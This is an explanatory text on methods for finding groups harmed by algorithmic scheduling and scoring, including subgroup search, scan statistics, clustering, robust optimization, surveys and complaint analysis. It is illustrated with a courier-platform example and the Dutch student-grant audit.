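A description is usually a list of conditions joined by AND, such as "no evening bookings AND tenure under a year". Each condition refers to a recorded feature, so a manager can read the result and look up who fits it. A common quality function for finding losses is

q(S) = (n_S / n)^α × (m − m_S)

Here n_S is the number of people whom the description S covers, and m_S is their average change. For everyone in the data, the number is n and the average change is m. The exponent α, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much a group's size counts. At α = 0 size is ignored, so a single courier who fared badly could rank first. At α = 1 a group twice as large gets the same score with half the gap.

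The number of possible descriptions grows quickly with the number of conditions. There are 4,060 ways to choose three conditions from 30, and about 4.5 million ways to choose three from 300. Beam search skips most of them. It starts with an empty description that covers everybody, tries adding each condition separately, and keeps only the best few results, a number called the beam width. It then extends each of those by one more condition, keeps the best few again, and repeats until the descriptions reach a set length.

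Suppose the courier platform also records tenure, vehicle and bookings during school holidays, all from before the evening reward launched. The table shows the first round of a beam search and two descriptions from the second round.

| Description | Couriers | Average weekly change | Quality, α = 1 | Quality, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evening bookings | 200 | −€24.72 | 5.71 | 12.77 |
| Few bookings in school holidays | 250 | −€10.03 | 3.47 | 6.94 |
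| Tenure under a year | 300 | +€1.80 | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Rides a bicycle | 500 | +€4.86 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| No evening bookings AND few in school holidays | 60 | −€73.00 | 4.61 | 18.82 |
| No evening bookings AND tenure under a year | 60 | −€33.90 | 2.26 | 9.24 |

With a beam width of two, the program extends only the top two rows. The best description overall depends on α. With α = 1 it is "no evening bookings", and with α = 0.5 it is the narrower group of 60, of whom 50 care for dependents in the evening. The wider group includes 72 of the 80 carers but makes their loss look small, while the narrower group shows most of the loss but leaves out 30 carers. Running both settings and reading both results takes little effort.

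In *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery*, Gamberger and Lavrač (2011) combined beam search, an adjustable quality measure of this kind and an expert's judgement to find groups of patients at risk. Later results show how much the size setting matters. In *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026), a new method with an explicit size penalty found subgroups that averaged 3.5% of the people in a dataset on unemployment, while three existing methods without such a control returned subgroups containing about half of the people. A description that fits half the workforce is of little use to an employer looking for harm concentrated in a small group.

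### The loss that the average hides

The 200 couriers with no earlier evening bookings lose €24.72 a week on average, and the other 800 gain €10.98. The search has found a group that includes the carers, but its average loss is only about a quarter of what each carer loses, because 128 of the 200 switched to evening work and gained €12 a week each. A platform that investigates only groups losing more than €50 a week on average would ignore this one.

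The problem is easier to see if the program compares the share of couriers who lost at least a fifth of their pay, which is 36% among the 200 and 1% among everyone else. This share is often a better target than the average when losses are concentrated.

The analyst could also add a condition from after the launch, such as "still no evening bookings a month later". This narrows the 200 to the 72 carers and shows the full €90 loss, though the other eight carers still fall outside the description. But the result nearly restates the ranking's rule, since couriers who don't work evenings don't earn a reward for evenings. The platform would know which couriers to phone, but would have to ask them why they didn't switch.

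### When beam search drops the wrong description

Beam search can miss a group defined by two conditions if neither condition looks bad alone. Suppose a warehouse moves some shifts to 6:00, which harms only the workers on those shifts who live on bus line 12, where the first bus leaves at 6:30. Most early starters drive and like finishing early, so "starts at 6:00" looks fine. Most workers on the bus line start later, so "lives on line 12" also looks fine. The program drops both conditions before it can combine them.

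An exact search avoids this by calculating the best score that any extension of a description could reach. *What makes my queries slow?* (2021), which applies subgroup discovery to slow database queries, uses these limits to discard whole branches of the search safely. In the courier example, 35 of the 500 cyclists are carers. With α = 1, no extension of "rides a bicycle" can score above 3.28, the score of a group containing only those 35. "No evening bookings" already scores 5.71, so the program can skip every description that mentions a bicycle.

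These limits exist only for some quality functions, but beam search works with any of them, which is one reason *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) gives for using it. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) found beam search 10 to 100 times faster than a search with a general-purpose solver. For a workforce of a few thousand, an analyst can often run an exact search over pairs of conditions, which would catch the bus passengers.

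### Scan statistics

A scan statistic starts with what the analyst expected to happen to each person, and searches for the group whose outcomes depart from it most. Epidemiologists use the same idea to look for outbreaks. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) adapts it to predictions, in a method called bias scan. The starting assumption is that everyone's predicted probability of some event is correct. The alternative is that within a group S the true odds are q times the predicted odds. The group's score is

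F(S) = log [ P(data | odds in S are q times as high) / P(data | all predictions correct) ]

with q set to whatever value fits the group best.

If 6% of couriers lose at least a fifth of their pay in an ordinary month, the analyst would expect 12 such losses among the 200 with no evening bookings. In the example there are 72, which gives the group a score of about 80. A group of ten couriers with eight such losses would score about 18, and a single courier with such a loss would score 2.8. The analyst doesn't have to choose an exponent, because the formula weighs a group's size against the gap by how unlikely its losses would be at the ordinary rate.

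Bias scan also allows OR within a feature, as in "district 2, 5 or 9 AND bicycle or scooter". With ten districts, four vehicles and seven time bands, this gives almost two million possible groups. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) describes a search that improves the choice of values for one feature at a time until the score stops rising, then repeats from several random starting points. Ten districts can form 1,023 combinations, but a mathematical property of the score lets the program put the districts in order and check only a small number of combinations.

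The result depends on how well the platform estimates the expectation. If it bases the 6% on months when the evening reward was already running, the expectation will already include the carers' losses. Some versions also need a label. The method in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) estimates what would happen to members of a protected class if membership made no difference, then scans for subgroups within that class whose outcomes differ from the estimate. To find that older women in one district fare badly, it would need data that record who is a woman.

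### Clustering people first

A clustering program groups people whose records look alike, and the analyst describes the groups only afterwards. Ordinary clustering does not use outcomes, so it might sort couriers by vehicle and district and spread the carers across every cluster.

Hierarchical bias-aware clustering, the method used in the Dutch audit described below, starts with everyone in one cluster. It repeatedly picks the cluster in which the outcome varies most and splits it in two by similarity, keeping the split if both parts exceed a minimum size. Because outcomes determine only which cluster to split, and not how to split it, the split may not separate the people who lost from the people who gained.

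### The Dutch student-grant audit

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) gave each recipient a risk score from 0 to 180 to help choose whose address to check. The score depended mainly on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk". A 20-year-old living between five and ten kilometres from their parents scored 78 in the lowest levels of vocational education and 52 at university. DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

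Ethnicity was not among the inputs. DUO told the broadcaster NOS that it did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on them, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). DUO also had no column for living with a brother or an aunt, which a lawyer for several accused students pointed out is more common among students with ethnic minority roots.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether clustering could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. They used DUO's records for 2014 and 2019, which cover 298,882 students. Their main analysis uses 2014, the last year in which students at every level could get the grant. It includes 214,599 students, after excluding 34,050 whose risk category was "unknown".

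The program used only education, age and distance, grouped into bands that allow 160 combinations. It measured bias as the share of students in a cluster whom DUO's score classified as high risk. Holstege and colleagues could not use the share classified wrongly, because DUO's staff had reviewed only 3,179 students. The measure therefore shows how often students in each cluster were classified as high risk, but not whether those classifications were correct.

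They tried minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 and chose the one that gave the best-separated clusters. To avoid mistaking a quirk of the data for a real difference, they built the clusters on 80% of the records and tested them on the remaining 20%. The program found three clusters:

| Students in the cluster | Number | High risk | Non-European migration background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
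| All at university, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

In the reserved records, 49% of the students in the vocational cluster were high risk, compared with 14% of everyone else. The 2019 data gave two clusters with a similar contrast, 46% against 17%.

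The last column of the table comes from a later check. Statistics Netherlands would not release any individual's background, but it supplied the share of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. This category covers students who were born outside Europe or have a parent who was. Every combination falls wholly inside one cluster, so Holstege and colleagues could average the shares within each cluster. The cluster with the most high-risk students also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background.

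The government had by then apologized for indirect discrimination, and it later announced €61 million in compensation. The evidence that led to the apology did not come from clustering. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, the foundation that also built the clustering tool, compared groups directly using the new statistics and confirmed the pattern. Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score. According to Algorithm Audit, the first public warning had come from lawyers, who told journalists that 367 of their 376 clients in such cases had a migration background.

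### What the clustering would have shown alone

Without the migration statistics, the audit would have reported that vocational students living near their parents were far more likely to be high risk. Anyone could have learned that from the scoring table, which gave extra points for exactly those features. The discovery was who these students were, which the clustering couldn't show. At best, the result would have prompted somebody at DUO to ask why some students move out but stay close to home.

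The cluster might have deserved attention anyway. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* argues that scoring vocational students higher was itself discrimination based on socio-economic status. It also reports that DUO failed to properly investigate several credible warnings between 2010 and 2023, including concerns from its own employees. DUO might therefore have dismissed a cluster too.

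The cluster also describes the affected group imprecisely, because only half of its members were high risk. A search for rules would have done better. Under DUO's scoring table, every vocational student under 25 who lived within five kilometres of a parent scored at least 60, so these three conditions define a group in which everyone was high risk.

Which students end up in the worst cluster also depends on the settings. In an earlier run, Algorithm Audit set the minimum cluster size at 25,000 students. The worst cluster then had 27,196 students, all in the upper levels of vocational education, and 53% of them were high risk. Students at the lowest levels, of whom 63% had a non-European background, were in other clusters. An investigator who interviewed only members of the worst cluster would have missed them.

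The larger disparity arose after the scoring, when staff chose whom to check. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be among the 2,810 selected in 2014. Even among students with low scores, they were 1.8 times as likely to be selected. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that the work instructions, which excluded student houses from home visits, may explain part of the disparity. Staff also considered whether a student lived with relatives and how many people shared the floor space.

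The clustering program had none of that information. An analyst could have rerun it with "selected for a check" as the outcome. The vocational cluster would probably have stood out again, but the analyst still would not have learned about the aunt's spare room.

### Where two populations differ

A search for low pay can return people whom the optimizer never harmed. Couriers who work six hours a week earn little under any ranking, so they would top the list. The useful comparison is between people under the old ranking and similar people under the new one, as in an A/B test. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, designed a search for such comparisons. Given two populations, it looks for the description within which their outcomes differ most, by maximizing

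G(s) × E(s) − λC(s)

E(s) measures how much the two populations' outcomes differ among the people whom description s covers. G(s) rises with the share of each population that s covers. C(s) measures how much outcomes within the group still vary with the recorded features, and λ sets the penalty for that variation.

The penalty guards against blaming the ranking for a difference that has another cause. If a larger share of the couriers under the new ranking own cars, and cars raise earnings, the two populations will differ even if the ranking has no effect. Xu and Vreeken prove that the remaining difference is causal if C(s) is zero and the recorded features include every common cause. In a randomized test, the difference is causal even without these conditions.

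Their program, DiffSub, adjusts all the thresholds in a rule together instead of adding conditions one at a time. It replaces each sharp condition, such as "age between 36 and 63", with a smooth curve, tunes the thresholds by gradient descent, and gradually sharpens the curves into a readable rule. So nobody has to cut age or income into bands beforehand, and DiffSub is less likely than beam search to discard half of a useful combination.

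Xu and Vreeken compared DiffSub with ordinary subgroup discovery on records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals, with men and women as the two populations. The ordinary search returned patients under 74 without coronary artery or cerebrovascular disease. These patients died less often than others, but men and women among them fared about equally. DiffSub returned diabetic patients who were not Black and had neither cerebrovascular disease nor hypertension. Mortality in this group was not high overall, so an ordinary search would miss it, but men died much more often than women.

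The two populations can also be two models' results for the same people. On a standard income dataset, DiffSub found that a simple model misclassified 20% of people without a PhD who had medium to high capital gains, while a more flexible model misclassified 3%. An employer could compare old and new versions of a scheduler this way.

On a medical benchmark with known treatment effects, DiffSub's error in estimating the effect within its subgroup was 1.73, rising to 3.77 without the penalty. A method that gives no readable description did better, at 1.19. Xu and Vreeken treat the groups that DiffSub finds as hypotheses for further investigation. DiffSub finds only one group per run, so an analyst has to remove that group's members and search again to find another.

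DiffSub measures difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reflects how easily one could tell the two populations apart, not how many euros separate them. If every courier in a group earned exactly €400 under one ranking, the divergence would be at its maximum whether they all earned €412 or €310 under the other. The framework also accepts the Wasserstein distance, which is in euros. In the courier example, it is €40.08 for the 200 couriers with no evening bookings and €12.78 for the others. Both measures treat gains and losses alike, so the analyst still has to check whether a group gained or lost.

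The penalty doesn't help with the dilution either. If no recorded feature separates the 72 carers from the 128 who switched, C(s) is zero for the 200, even though some lost €90 and the rest gained €12.

### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

Some records, such as images and free text, have no columns to build conditions from. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, 2026) used 223,228 chest X-rays to look for groups of patients whom a diagnostic model served badly. They trained the diagnostic model to detect an enlarged heart and reserved 22,281 images for testing. A general-purpose image model then turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a clustering program grouped the X-rays by those numbers and the diagnostic model's predictions.

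The program found 15 groups. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them, compared with 80% to 94% across 17 conventional groups defined by features such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray. The share of enlarged hearts that the model detected ranged from 10% to 98% in the discovered groups and from 39% to 60% in the conventional ones.

Part of this contrast follows from the method. Because the clustering used the model's predictions, it could group together images that the model classified as positive. The group with the lowest accuracy fits this pattern, since the model detected 98% of its enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2% of its normal ones. A search of shift records that included the assigned shifts as features would have the same flaw, because its groups would partly reproduce the schedule.

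Other groups were more informative. In one, where men with a high body-mass index were overrepresented, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. Another included many patients with pacemakers, which annotators had marked on only 200 of the test images. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that whole group, without using the pacemaker labels. Balanced accuracy on the pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Both the gain and the sample are small, but the result suggests that a discovered group can stand in for a characteristic that few records mention.

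Some groups had no explanation. In one, the model detected 22% of the enlarged hearts, and nothing in the records set the patients apart. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a specialist even before anyone understands why the model does poorly on them. An employer could likewise phone the people in an unexplained cluster and ask what has changed for them.

To test whether the method could find known groups, the researchers added two artificial marks, a vertical line and a hospital tag, to some of the images. The clustering separated all four combinations of marks, although the marks had a strong effect by design. Real groups are less stable. When the researchers replaced the general-purpose image model with a biomedical one, the gaps were about as large but the groups changed. One now consisted of older patients, and none was linked to body-mass index. A single run therefore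 can't rule out other groups.

### Groups a search will miss

Every method here works only if the harmed people differ from others in some recorded way. Suppose the carers among the couriers had started providing care only after the launch, so that their earlier bookings looked like everyone else's. Any large group the program could describe would then contain about 8% carers and gain about €3.84 on average. A wider beam or a better quality function would not help. The platform would have to obtain new information or infer which couriers were carers.

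Analysts sometimes remove the trace of a harmed group by dropping incomplete records. Many of the students whom the Dutch audit left out were migrants, including refugees, whose parents' address DUO did not have. Leaving them out probably did little damage to the audit, since the score gave them no risk points and DUO gave them low priority. In a system that treats missing information as suspicious, the same step would delete the records of the people who fare worst. Analysts can keep such records and use "address unknown" as one of the conditions that define a subgroup.

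Very small groups are also hard to find. Imagine four couriers who have their children every other week and lose €200 each. With α = 1 their group scores 0.82, far below the 5.71 for "no evening bookings". With α = 0.5 it scores 12.89, slightly above the 12.77 for the larger group. But the lower exponent also raises the score of any four couriers who happened to have a bad month, so an analyst has to correct for the number of groups tried before trusting any result. The Dutch audit could not have found a group this small, because the lowest minimum cluster size it used was 5,000 students for 2014 and 1,000 for 2019.

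People who leave can distort a search just as they distort a ledger. If all 72 carers with no evening bookings quit, the remaining carers show a gain of €12, slightly more than the other 800 couriers. The platform can catch this by searching the pre-launch list of couriers with departure as the target. That list won't include carers who never signed up because the work required evenings.

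## When the records do not contain the circumstance

When no search of the records can find the harmed people, an employer can still protect whoever loses most without knowing who they are, guess people's circumstances from their behaviour, or ask them.

### Protecting whoever is worst off

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the usual goal of a low average loss with a low loss for the worst-performing subset above a set size. In machine learning, a loss is usually a penalty for a wrong prediction. For the thousand couriers, it could be the euros each person loses per week. The simplest version minimizes a quantity called conditional value at risk:

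CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(0, ℓ − η) ]

Here ℓ is a person's loss, α is the size of the subset as a share of everyone, and η is a threshold. The best η is the loss that separates the worst-off share α from the rest, so the formula gives the average loss within that share. With α at 8%, the average loss under the evening reward is €90. With α at 25%, the worst-off 250 couriers include 170 winners, and the average loss falls to €20.64. A platform using this objective would keep the old ranking unless it set α above 68%.

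No group that makes up at least a share α of the population can have a higher average loss than the worst-off share α. Reducing the average loss of that worst-off share therefore lowers an upper limit on the average loss of every such group, including groups that nobody can describe, and the analyst only has to choose α.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues brought distributionally robust optimization (DRO) into fairness research in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) because they were worried that poorly served users would leave. A speech recognizer that works badly for some accents drives those speakers away, so the next version has less of their speech to learn from and works even worse for them. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training had almost eliminated one group after 500 rounds, while DRO kept both.

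Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers retyped tweets with the help of these systems, rated them, and said whether they would keep using them. The researchers fed the answers into a simulation of users joining and leaving. DRO raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets.

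They considered the method unsuitable for loans or admissions, partly because the worst-off subset may not match the groups known to face discrimination. This mismatch matters less to an employer who is looking for unlabelled groups and has no particular demographic in mind.

The method needs a record of each person's loss, but not the reason for it. *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders* (2025) studies how to divide deliveries so that no courier's burden is much above an equal share. If burden is measured by distance, the rule protects a courier from long routes, but it counts a short trip at eight in the evening as a small burden even for someone who has to hire a babysitter.

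### Noise that looks like a harmed group

DRO gives the most weight to the largest losses, and some of those come from mistakes in the data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this in *DORO* on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training and very unstable. It became stable after they removed the 1,000 worst-fitting of 5,049 records. When they then deliberately mislabelled 20% of the remaining records, ordinary training hardly suffered, but DRO got worse again.

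Their remedy is to ignore the small share ε of examples with the largest losses and apply DRO to the rest. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with DRO, and 72.2% with the trimmed version. But Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the final model and its settings, and they found no satisfactory way to do so without them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that Zhai and colleagues' algorithm has no guarantee of converging and can fail even at estimating an average.

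Trimming can also discard the people it should protect. Suppose six payroll errors each show a false loss of €400, and four parents who have their children every other week really lose €200 each. With ε at 1%, the program ignores the ten largest losses among the thousand couriers, which are the six errors and the four parents.

Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found the same difficulty with images that an attacker had planted in training data. A method meant to find neglected groups in bird photographs flagged 94.6% of the smallest group and 98.5% of the planted images. In another test, a defence that removed suspicious images cut accuracy in the worst-served group from 55% to 41%. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, error size alone cannot distinguish a real minority from planted data.

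An employer is in a better position than these programs, because someone can look up a suspicious payslip. Ordinary bad luck is harder to rule out. If 60 couriers lose a fifth of their pay through bad luck in any month, and the new ranking causes similar losses for 80 carers, the worst-off 80 will include only about 46 carers. Changing the ranking would do little for the other 34, because it didn't cause their losses.

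### Replies to the objection

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving extra weight only to errors that cluster in the recorded features. The method alternates between training a model that makes the predictions and a second model that identifies combinations of features and outcomes where the first does badly, and raises the weight of those cases. Errors scattered at random are hard to locate, so they should get less weight.

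On an income dataset, the method raised the score for the smallest group from 0.875 to 0.942. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the reoffending data, the score for the worst-served group fell from 0.674 to 0.658. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the difference partly to mislabelled outcomes and partly to how well race and sex can be predicted from the other records. A simple model guessed race correctly 90% of the time in the income data and 61% of the time in the reoffending data. But about 85% of the people in the income data are white, so guessing "white" for everyone would be almost as accurate there as the model.

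This reply to the outlier objection does not cover groups whose shared circumstance is missing from the records. The method can distinguish a group from noise only when recorded features indicate who belongs to it, and Lahoti and colleagues say they can guarantee nothing without such a signal.

A small sample of people whose group is known may help more. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) used such a sample to guide the weights for a larger set of data without group labels. Almost all the mislabelled minority cases received weights near zero, while most of the correctly labelled ones received more weight than majority cases. To use this method, a courier platform would have to ask some couriers about their circumstances and check their answers carefully.

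Errors that fall mainly on the minority are a particular problem. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) avoids selecting cases by their loss, and its tests suggest that correcting a label by comparing it with similar records becomes unreliable when errors are concentrated in small groups. Payroll errors could be concentrated this way if most occur when someone starts or ends leave.

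### Letting a program form its own groups

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, take a different approach from DRO. Their program divides people into K groups and trains a separate prediction model for each. Let R_k(h) be the error rate of model h in group k, h_k that group's own model, and h₀ a single model for everybody. The program tries to make this sum large on average across the groups:

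[R_k(h₀) − R_k(h_k)] + (1/K) Σⱼ [R_k(hⱼ) − R_k(h_k)]

The first part is positive if the group does better with its own model than with the shared one, and the second is positive if it does better with its own model than with the other groups' models. A division that meets both conditions for every group is "fair without harm" in the paper's sense, although some individuals may still do worse.

With two groups, the method was more accurate than a single model on all five datasets tested. On German credit records it reached 74.2%, compared with 70.7% for one model and 65.9% for separate models for men and women. The gain on data about violent reoffending deserves little weight because it was about half a percentage point, and the paper gives two accuracies more than a point apart for what appears to be the same test.

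Cai and colleagues prove that their groups can do at least as well as a division by the hidden attribute if the recorded features determine that attribute and the program learns the connection. Lahoti's method depends on the recorded features in the same way. Cai and colleagues also found that the program tended to put most people into one group, so they added a penalty that pushes the groups towards equal size. With two groups of 500 couriers, the 80 carers could make up at most 16% of either group.

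The method suits predictions better than allocations. A clinic could use a separate model for each group to predict missed appointments, and a better prediction for one patient does not have to make another's worse. But couriers compete for the same slots, so the groups cannot all have the rankings they prefer.

### Guessing from who does not respond

The carers among the thousand couriers stood out because they did not respond to the evening reward. Electricity companies have run a similar experiment by charging more at peak times. Ohio State University's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases costs, compromises health for some users* describes a study of 7,487 participants in one such trial. Bills rose more for elderly people and people with disabilities, who were less likely than others to cut their peak use. The researcher Nicole Sintov attributed this to a lack of flexibility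 that they could not control.

Children can have a similar effect. *Changing Demand*, an Australian study based on 44 interviews and a survey of over 500 households with children, found that family routines concentrate energy use in the late afternoon and early evening, which makes it hard for parents to move it to other times.

But some people fail to respond because they haven't noticed the change. *Supporting Vulnerable Consumers to Access Dynamic Time of Use Tariffs* (Changeworks, 2023) found that 30% of the British consumers it classed as non-vulnerable, and 38% of those it classed as vulnerable, did not know what electricity tariff they were on. Suppose 30% of the 128 couriers who preferred daytime work also missed the announcement of the evening reward. Then 110 couriers would still have no evening bookings, 72 of them carers and 38 unaware of the reward, and a guess that all 110 were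 carers would be wrong for more than a third of them. The platform could send everyone a clear message about the reward and count again a month later, which would remove some of the 38 from the count.

Someone who does respond may still be constrained. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How we can make Time of Use Pricing work for everyone* reports that low-income and Hispanic households turned off their air conditioning more often than others but did not reduce their peak use any more. They seem to have made a larger sacrifice for the same reduction. Similarly, a courier who leaves a toddler with a ten-year-old sister to work an evening slot looks flexible in the booking log, because it records only that the courier accepted the slot.

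Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey of the field, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that a weak proxy can make bias appear smaller or larger than it is. With couriers, the direction depends on who is wrongly included in the inferred group. Couriers who switched to evenings make the carers' loss look smaller, as they did in the subgroup search, while those who missed the announcement lost money and make the group look bigger.

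### The intrusion of guessing

A correct guess about someone's circumstances can do more harm than a wrong one. A program that infers a pregnancy from cancelled shifts may reveal it to a manager before the woman has told anyone. A wrong guess can also lose someone work if, say, a manager passes over a childless woman because the software marked her as a probable mother.

Ordinary records can reveal a lot about a household. *How good is good enough?* (2015) describes earlier research that predicted household characteristics from half-hourly electricity readings in more than 4,000 Irish homes. Features such as the ratio of morning to midday use helped, because a household of five uses electricity at different times of day from a person living alone.

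The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) limits what data platforms may collect as well as what they may infer. A platform may not collect personal data about people while they are not offering or performing work. It could count a courier's empty evening slots but not track her phone to learn where she spends those evenings. According to Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, most of the directive's provisions on algorithmic management apply whatever contract a worker has, so they also cover self-employed couriers.

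A platform can reduce the intrusion by estimating only whether someone seems unable to move to evenings, not the reason. This estimate would cover a father with young children, a student with evening classes and a patient on dialysis without distinguishing between them. It would still be sensitive, since a manager could use it to favour more flexible couriers. The safest use is to total the losses of everyone the program flags and then delete the individual estimates.

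### Asking people

Of these options, only asking can reveal the reason for a constraint, but people have to be willing to answer. There seems to be little evidence on how many workers tell their employers why they can't work certain hours, and the closest figures come from other settings. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta's platforms. They also report that some people withhold their gender in health surveys because they value their privacy or think the question is irrelevant, and that some job applicants withhold it in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination.

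Workers have a similar reason to keep quiet about children or illness if the person asking also assigns the shifts, and their silence distorts survey results. Suppose 80 of the platform's 1,000 couriers are carers, and 15% of them answer a survey, compared with 30% of the other couriers. The platform receives 288 answers, 12 of them from carers. If it assumes that the respondents are typical, it will estimate that it has 42 carers.

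Randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s, protects respondents' privacy. In one version, each courier privately flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and answers truthfully on tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual. If all thousand take part, about 540 will say yes. The platform subtracts the 500 it expects from heads and doubles the remaining 40 to get 80. But the number of heads varies by chance, so the estimate will usually fall anywhere between about 20 and 140. This makes the method work poorly for small groups.

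An anonymous survey also can't show what the carers lost, because nobody can match the answers to pay records. Lahoti and colleagues mention research in which a trusted third party holds the sensitive data. A union or a university could collect the answers, link them to pay records and return only averages. Couriers would have to trust the third party, and each average would have to cover enough people to hide any individual.

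An availability form can collect some of this information during ordinary scheduling. It could offer "can work", "would rather not" and "cannot", with an optional reason. The nurse-rostering contest applies a 30-point penalty for each missing nurse, so a 40-point penalty for ignoring a "cannot" would make the program leave a shift one nurse short rather than assign someone who answered "cannot".

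Some nurses would then tick "cannot" because they wanted to sleep in. Requiring proof would discourage this, but it would also discourage nurses with private reasons. The hospital could instead give every nurse the same small number of "cannot" entries each month and ask for a reason only from those who need more. A nurse who is alone with her children every night would soon run out, so she would still have to give a reason.

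### What surveys of retail workers found

The Shift Project, run by sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett, surveys US retail and food service workers about their schedules and home lives. It recruits them through social media ads, so they don't have to answer through their employers. Many of these workers have just-in-time schedules, with short notice, on-call shifts and late changes.

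Researchers learned what to look for from early interviews. For *On-Call Job, On-Call Family* (2016), Carrillo, Harknett and colleagues interviewed 25 service-sector parents in the San Francisco Bay Area at length. Parents with stable schedules could often take turns caring for their children. Those with unstable schedules often went through what the researchers call a "child-care scramble", piecing together care as each shift came up. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common this pattern is.

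*Who Cares if Parents have Unpredictable Work Schedules?* (Harknett, Schneider and Luhr, 2019) examined how just-in-time schedules relate to childcare, using a 2017 and 2018 survey of 3,653 parents of children under ten. It linked on-call work and last-minute schedule changes to greater reliance on siblings to look after younger children, as well as to the extra childcare arrangements and unsupervised children mentioned earlier.

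The project also linked unstable schedules to hunger and other hardship in the household, and to anxiety and acting out among children (Schneider and Harknett, 2019, *It's About Time*). The same study found that women of colour were among the workers most exposed to such schedules. An audit by race and sex might have shown who got the worst schedules, but it would not have shown the effects of those schedules at home.

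Employers' records show that a shift changed, but not that a ten-year-old was babysitting. *Parenting Without Predictability* (Luhr, Schneider and Harknett, 2022) found that mothers with unstable schedules had more trouble arranging childcare and were more likely to miss work. A scheduler that scores reliability would count a missed shift against the mother, even if her unstable schedule caused it.

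These surveys show only associations, and they compare scheduling practices across many employers, so they cannot show what one company's software did to its own staff. A retailer could investigate its software's effects by listing the shifts employees missed within a day or two of a schedule change and having someone outside management ask those employees what went wrong.

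## Detecting harmed groups from complaints

Some people complain about a loss before anyone asks them. A courier who writes to support about a bad month may mention the circumstance missing from the booking log. But support staff usually answer complaints one at a time, and one courier's bad month could have many causes. To learn whether the ranking caused the losses, someone has to count the complaints and check whether one kind of courier sends more than their share.

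### Comparing shares

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to do this while complaints are still arriving. For each group, they compare its share of all complaints, μ, with its share of the people the system affects, μ⁰. The test weighs two hypotheses:

H₀: μ < βμ⁰ and H₁: μ > βμ⁰

The operator sets β, the degree of over-representation it considers worrying. If β is 2, a group that makes up 8% of couriers becomes a concern once it reliably sends more than 16% of the complaints. Groups can overlap, so one complaint can count towards "cyclists", "under 25" and "cyclists under 25".

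Suppose that in the month after the platform introduces the evening reward, 10% of the 80 carers and 1% of the other 920 couriers complain. The other couriers earn more than before, but some still complain about a broken app or a rude restaurant. The platform should expect about 17 complaints, eight of them from carers. Carers would then send 47% of the complaints, almost six times their 8% share of the couriers.

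The result depends heavily on how often carers complain:

| Carers who complain | Complaints expected | From carers | Carers' share of complaints | Share of complaints ÷ share of couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.2 | 8.0 | 47% | 5.8 |
| 5% | 13.2 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.8 |
| 2% | 10.8 | 1.6 | 15% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 0.8 | 8% | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 9.6 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.5 |

The carers lose €90 a week in every row. If they complain at the same 1% rate as everyone else, their complaints don't reveal the harm. If they complain less, a manager who trusts the complaint file would conclude that the ranking suits them.

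### Testing after every complaint

An operator that waits a year before analyzing complaints leaves people with their losses in the meantime, so it makes sense to check as complaints arrive. But repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If an analyst runs a test with a 5% error rate ten times at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A sequential test keeps that chance at 5%, however often the analyst checks.

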